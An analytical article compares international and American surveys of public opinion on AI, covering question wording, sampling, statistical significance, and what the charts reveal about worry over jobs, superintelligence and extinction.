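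Subtracting the nervous share from the excited share removes some of this effect. Japan ranked sixth of the 30 countries on that measure, with a difference of 17 points, but joint 19th for seeing more benefits than drawbacks. Sixth is closer to its place in the World Risk Poll, where it had the second-largest lead for "mostly help". The Japanese may be less inclined to agree with statements about AI products, rather than especially gloomy about the products.

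Gallup and Pew both interviewed Kenyans face to face, but their results differed. In Gallup's World Risk Poll, 57% expected AI to do mostly harm, among the highest shares anywhere. In Pew's survey, 31% were mainly concerned, slightly below the median. Fewer than half of Kenyans told Pew that they had heard or read even a little about AI. Those who had never heard of it may have based their answers to Gallup almost entirely on its description of thinking robots. Opinion in Kenya could also have changed in the four years between the surveys.

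Asking about the next 20 years doesn't seem to make the results match either. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2024 how AI would affect the United States over that period, 17% expected a positive impact and 35% a negative one. The negative share is almost the same as the 34% who answered "mostly harm" in the World Risk Poll, but the positive share is about half of that poll's.

### Whether there is a middle answer

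Pew's results look gloomy partly because respondents could choose "equally concerned and excited", which was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries. It drew 61% of South Koreans, 55% of Japanese and 53% of Germans. Gallup didn't offer a balanced answer, and hardly anyone volunteered one.

A middle answer lowers the shares on both sides, but it doesn't seem to reorder countries much. One way to check is to leave out everyone who felt both equally or gave no answer, and see how many of the rest were mainly concerned. The share is 83% in both the United States and Brazil, 70% in Indonesia, 63% in Germany and 42% in South Korea. Brazil and the United States are still at the worried end, and South Korea is still at the other. (People in the middle might not divide in the same way if they had to choose, so this is only a rough check.)

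Missing answers matter more in some countries. In India, 19% were mainly concerned, the second-lowest share after South Korea, but about 26% of Indians gave no answer. Among those who chose a side, 54% were mainly concerned. Indians still look less worried than people in most other countries, but the 19% figure exaggerates the difference.

### When the survey was done

The age of the World Risk Poll does not seem to explain the conflict, even though opinion has changed since ChatGPT. The first Ipsos wave, which ran from 19 November to 3 December 2021, took place during Gallup's 2021 fieldwork. It already found emerging economies more optimistic about AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022).

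In the World Risk Poll, 59% of Germans expected AI to mostly help, but in the first wave of the Ipsos survey, only about 37% saw more benefits than drawbacks. The 37% is calculated from Stanford HAI's figures, which put the Ipsos share at 49% in 2025, up 12 points from the first wave. German opinion can't have changed by 20 points within a few months in 2021, so the difference must come from the questions or the samples.

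Pew interviewed people outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, a period that includes all of the Ipsos fieldwork, so timing can't explain why Brazil looks so different in the two surveys. Timing could still explain some differences between the World Risk Poll and the surveys of 2025 and 2026, as in Kenya.

### Are richer countries more pessimistic?

Economics Observatory, a British economics website, compared earlier Ipsos results with national income. In every country where income per person, adjusted for local prices, was below about $36,000, people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. People in richer countries were generally more cautious, except in Singapore. South Korea also looks like an exception in the 2025 data.

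The website also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found less optimism about AI's economic impact in more developed countries. The study suggests that people in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise and make up for missing skills, while workers in richer ones may know more about the dangers of technology and be more likely to have the office and service jobs that generative AI can do. Ipsos offers the related explanation that people in the most enthusiastic countries are much more likely to think AI will improve their economy. It also found that the age of the population was not mostly responsible.

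These reasons are plausible, but the pattern they explain may not exist outside online surveys. Most of the poorer countries in the Ipsos data have "connected" samples. The World Risk Poll, which used national samples, found the opposite, with more people in poorer countries expecting harm.

In Pew's survey, concern about AI was almost unrelated to national income. The median share of people who were mainly concerned was 31% in the nine poorer countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey) and 36% in the other 16. But more people gave no answer in some of the poorer countries. Among people who were either mainly concerned or mainly excited, the median share who were concerned was 65% in the poorer countries and 69% in the others, a small difference compared with the range within each group.

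### Which differences hold up

The table compares five rich countries, so it largely avoids the problem of unrepresentative online samples.

| Country | World Risk Poll, 2021: mostly help / mostly harm | Ipsos, 2025: more benefits than drawbacks | Pew, 2025: more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70% / 15% | 67% | 16% |
| Japan | 62% / 13% | 48% | 28% |
| Germany | 59% / 20% | 49% | 29% |
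| Sweden | 58% / 14% | 43% | 31% |
| United States | 32% / 34% | 42% | 50% |

Americans are more negative than Germans and Japanese in all three of these surveys and in Public First's. The gap is small in the Ipsos figures for benefits and drawbacks, but 64% of Americans said that AI products made them nervous, compared with 46% of Germans and 29% of Japanese. American pessimism is probably the most reliable finding about any single country. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain as more nervous and less excited than other countries, and Pew found above-median concern in all four.

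South Koreans were more positive than Americans about AI in general or AI products in all three surveys in the table. They were slightly more pessimistic than Americans about AI's effect on the job market.

The comparison between Germany and Brazil isn't consistent across surveys. Germans were much more hopeful than Latin Americans in the World Risk Poll and much less concerned than Brazilians in Pew's survey, but Brazilians were more positive in the Ipsos and Public First surveys. Indonesia's lead is also doubtful. It had the highest agreement of any country in the Ipsos survey, but in Pew's face-to-face interviews 32% of Indonesians were mainly concerned and 14% mainly excited, both close to the medians.

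## How much do the charts tell us about worry over AI risk?

Americans are more negative about AI than Germans or Japanese in several surveys, but those results don't show exactly what worries them. "AI risk" can mean at least four things, and a person can believe in any one without believing in the others.

| Meaning of "AI risk" | Our World in Data's charts | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
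| AI does more harm than good | AI's impact on society, by country and by group | What kind of harm, how bad and how likely |
| AI takes a person's job | Americans' worry about automation of their work | What happens to everyone else's job |
| Machines surpass people | Robot and human intelligence | Whether that would be good or bad |
| AI causes a catastrophe or human extinction | None | Everything |

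The two charts on self-driving cars are about something narrower, namely trust in one product.

Because the help-or-harm question includes the word "mostly", people have to weigh the good they expect from AI against the harm. The share who fear a catastrophe could therefore be higher or lower than the share who answer "mostly harm". Someone who thinks there is a 95% chance that AI will make their country healthier and richer, and a 5% chance that it will kill everyone, could sensibly answer "mostly help", even though 5% is an alarming chance of extinction. Someone else might expect AI to put millions of drivers and clerks out of work, think that talk of extinction is nonsense, and answer "mostly harm".

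Some people combine optimism about AI with fear of disaster. In September 2026, 34% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two shares add to 107%, so at least 7% of respondents gave both answers.

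### Worry about losing one's job

Worry about automation has probably risen among American workers. The share who were very or fairly worried that their type of work could be automated within their lifetime rose from 23% in 2021 to 33% in 2024, while the share who were not worried fell from 70% to 62%. These figures come from YouGov data reported in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research for the Centre for the Governance of AI. A later article for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, puts the worried share at 31% in early 2025 (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*). The chart also includes two later survey waves, from July 2025 and January 2026.

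With about 500 workers in each wave, the smallest change that stands out from chance is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/500) = 0.062

or about 6 points. The rises from 23% to 33% and from 23% to 31% both pass this test. The dip from 33% to 31% doesn't.

The test is slightly too easy, because weighting makes YouGov's samples less precise. For a poll of 1,128 people in August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave a margin of error of 3.8 points, about 1.3 times the 2.9 points for a simple random sample of that size. If the same factor applies to the automation survey, the threshold rises from 6 points to about 8. The ten-point rise still passes, but the eight-point rise is borderline. (The threshold is about a point lower for shares near 30% than for shares near 50%, so the smaller rise probably passes too.)

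Comparing the highest and lowest points on the chart can also mislead. Eleven waves make 55 possible pairs, and a few would probably differ by more than the threshold even if opinion never changed. But YouGov's separate British survey also shows the worried share rising, from 18% in 2019 to 25% in 2024 and 28% in early 2025.

The chart also divides workers by sex and into four age bands, and chance affects these smaller groups much more. If a wave has 250 men and 250 women, a gap between them must exceed about 9 points to be distinguishable from chance. In an age band of 125 people, a change between two waves must exceed about 12 points. Allowing for weighting would raise both thresholds, so small movements in these lines are very weak evidence of real change.

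Pew's much larger survey is better evidence on age. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among people aged 65 and over, the share rose from 58% to 63%.

People's worry about their own work is also a poor guide to their worry about jobs in general. In the August 2025 YouGov poll, 22% of employed Americans were worried about AI's effect on their current job, and 35% of people who hadn't retired were worried about their future career. But 62% of all respondents thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created. The automation chart covers only people's worry about their own work, so it isn't evidence that most Americans are relaxed about unemployment.

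### Machines that surpass people

Our World in Data's *Robot intelligence survey* (2026) describes the survey as tracking Americans' "concerns regarding robotic intelligence", but none of the five possible answers mentions concern. The answer that robots will become more intelligent than humans is only a prediction. Someone who looks forward to robot surgeons and someone who dreads robot soldiers could both choose it.

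The trend in this chart can also mislead. People can choose only one statement, so anyone who decides that most robots have already overtaken humans leaves the group who expect it "in the future". The line for that forecast could therefore fall because people had become either more or less impressed by machines, and readers need the "already" and "never" lines to tell which. With about 1,000 adults per wave, a change must exceed about 4 percentage points to stand out from chance, or nearly 6 after allowing for weighting.

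How people rate AI's intelligence depends heavily on what it is compared with. In a poll for The Economist from 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov found that 43% of Americans thought AI was currently worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, while 17% thought it was better. When a YouGov survey in July asked about "the average person", 33% said AI could think better and 29% said worse, according to YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* Opinion may have changed a little between the polls, but the average person is also a lower standard than humans at their best.

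People can fear AI without expecting it to surpass human intelligence. In October 2025, 61% of Americans told YouGov that AI would likely keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. If the headline accurately describes the same poll, at least a tenth of respondents thought this was likely and also thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

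### Catastrophe and extinction

Pollsters who ask directly about extinction get very different results. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 16% of Americans chose robots or AI when asked to name up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. More people chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Among adults under 30, 21% chose AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over, a gap only just large enough to be statistically significant. Men and women chose AI at nearly the same rate.

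A September 2026 poll produced a much higher figure. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) seem to describe the same survey. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) attributes it to the news outlet Politico. The Express Tribune mentions a "moderate risk", and people who consider a risk moderate aren't necessarily "terrified", the word in Landymore's headline.

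| Survey of Americans | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction (up to three choices) | 16% |
| YouGov for The Economist, May–June 2026 | If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22% |
| YouGov, November–December 2024 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
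| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

Most of the spread probably comes from the wording. The list of causes forces a comparison, so a person who worries a lot about AI but even more about war, climate change and disease won't choose AI. The statement about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and is worded as a certainty. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of everyone dying should disagree with it, as 50% of respondents did. But someone who thinks the chance is only 1% can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI could threaten survival.

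In a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler and colleagues note that when people say they are concerned about a risk, it's often unclear whether they think it is likely or only that it would be terrible if it happened. They also warn that asking about AI on its own can make worry about it look more important than it is. In early 2023, for example, 28% of Americans saw a real risk that AI could cause a breakdown of civilisation within 50 years, but this was the lowest share for any of the risks listed in the survey.

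AI has probably moved up the list since then. GZERO Media reported that in Public First's 2026 survey of 15 countries, just over a third of people counted AI development among their biggest worries for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Many described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. The question and the countries differed from those in 2023, so the two surveys don't show how large the change was.

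Fear of AI acting on its own is common, but Americans seem to fear human misuse more. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. A question about extinction doesn't separate these two fears unless it specifies the cause.

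### General concern since 2021

Pew's yearly question about AI in daily life is the best measure of how Americans' general concern has changed over time. The figures come from McClain and Park, and the latest survey, in June 2026, had 3,488 respondents.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
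| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 59% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months of ChatGPT. Overall concern has been flat since then only because changes in different age groups offset each other. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30, while it fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

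Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Pew's total for general concern about AI did not change over the same three years, so general concern is an unreliable measure of fear of catastrophe, even within one country.

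### The case for using the charts as evidence on AI risk

The World Risk Poll's main advantage is its coverage. In a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler and colleagues call the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in surveys about AI. Of the 112 studies whose sampling methods they could classify, only 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Gallup aims for such samples in over 100 countries. For many of those countries, the help-or-harm answers may be among the few national figures on AI. But the poll didn't include a question about extinction, so although Tanzanians were the most pessimistic people in the 2021 poll, we can't tell whether any of them had extinction in mind.

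YouGov's repeated questions are valuable because they provide good long-run data, which both reviews describe as scarce. The review for the Centre for the Governance of AI found no data on trends in worry about automation except YouGov's American and British surveys. Asking a question in the same words every six months prevents changes in wording from creating false trends. The meaning of those words can still change, though, and a worker who pictured factory robots in 2021 may have pictured a chatbot in 2025. The trend also applies only to the subject of the question, so more worry about jobs is not evidence of more worry about catastrophe.

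The World Risk Poll's open data includes each person's answers, so a researcher could check whether people who expected harm from AI would also feel unsafe in a driverless car. That would show something about what "harm" meant to them. The data still couldn't show what they thought about extinction, because interviewers didn't ask about it.

### The case against

The most serious objection to the charts is that the questions are vague. "Harm" might mean unemployment, surveillance, war or extinction, and people who are pessimistic about AI are often thinking of jobs. In May 2026, 51% of Americans were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 25% were optimistic, and YouGov (2026) treats worry about jobs as part of the explanation. Defenders of the charts can reply that precise questions have problems too, since results from polls on extinction range from 16% to 73%. A broad question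 at least doesn't suggest a particular disaster to respondents. The word "robot" may also distort answers less than it seems. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's review, Americans in a 2018 survey gave similar answers about which applications used the technology whether the question mentioned AI, robots or both.

That reply works if the aim is to measure general mood. It doesn't help anyone who wants to know how many people fear a catastrophe, and neither would newer answers to the same vague question.

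The age of the World Risk Poll data is easier to defend. The 2021 answers can serve as a baseline from before most people had used a chatbot, and pollsters can't go back and collect one now. We can't use those answers to judge opinion in 2026, especially given the jump in Pew's figures after ChatGPT. The baseline will be much more useful if Gallup asks the question again.

Many people also have no settled view. In 2021, about 30% of respondents worldwide had no opinion on the help-or-harm question, didn't know or refused to answer. This is as much a strength of the charts as a weakness, because they show how many people gave these responses. By contrast, only about 2% gave no answer to Quinnipiac's question about human survival, though it seems unlikely that almost every American has thought the matter through. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 34% said they understood what AI is "not very much"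 or "not at all".

### What a policymaker can infer

The help-or-harm charts are good evidence that the world had no consensus on AI before ChatGPT, and that a large minority expected harm. The automation chart is evidence that more American workers were worried in 2024 than in 2021, although most were not. None of these charts measures the share of people who fear a catastrophe, and the chart on robot intelligence doesn't measure fear at all.

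People who are optimistic about AI can also support regulating it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 34% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Even if all of the 14% who did not support the standards were optimists, the remaining 20 percentage points of optimists, or about 59% of them, would still have supported the standards. People in a country with a high "mostly help" share might be just as keen on safety rules as people elsewhere, and the charts provide no reason to assume otherwise.

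It is also risky to infer support for a particular policy from worry about automation. Dreksler and colleagues conclude in a Brookings article that such worry can raise support for unemployment benefits and compensation for lost jobs, but does little to raise support for education and retraining. But in a Spanish survey included in their longer review, worried people were more likely to favour fining firms and joining unions, and no more likely to favour higher unemployment benefits.

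The YouGov charts break down responses by age and sex but not by party, which is now one of the larger divisions in American opinion on AI. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).
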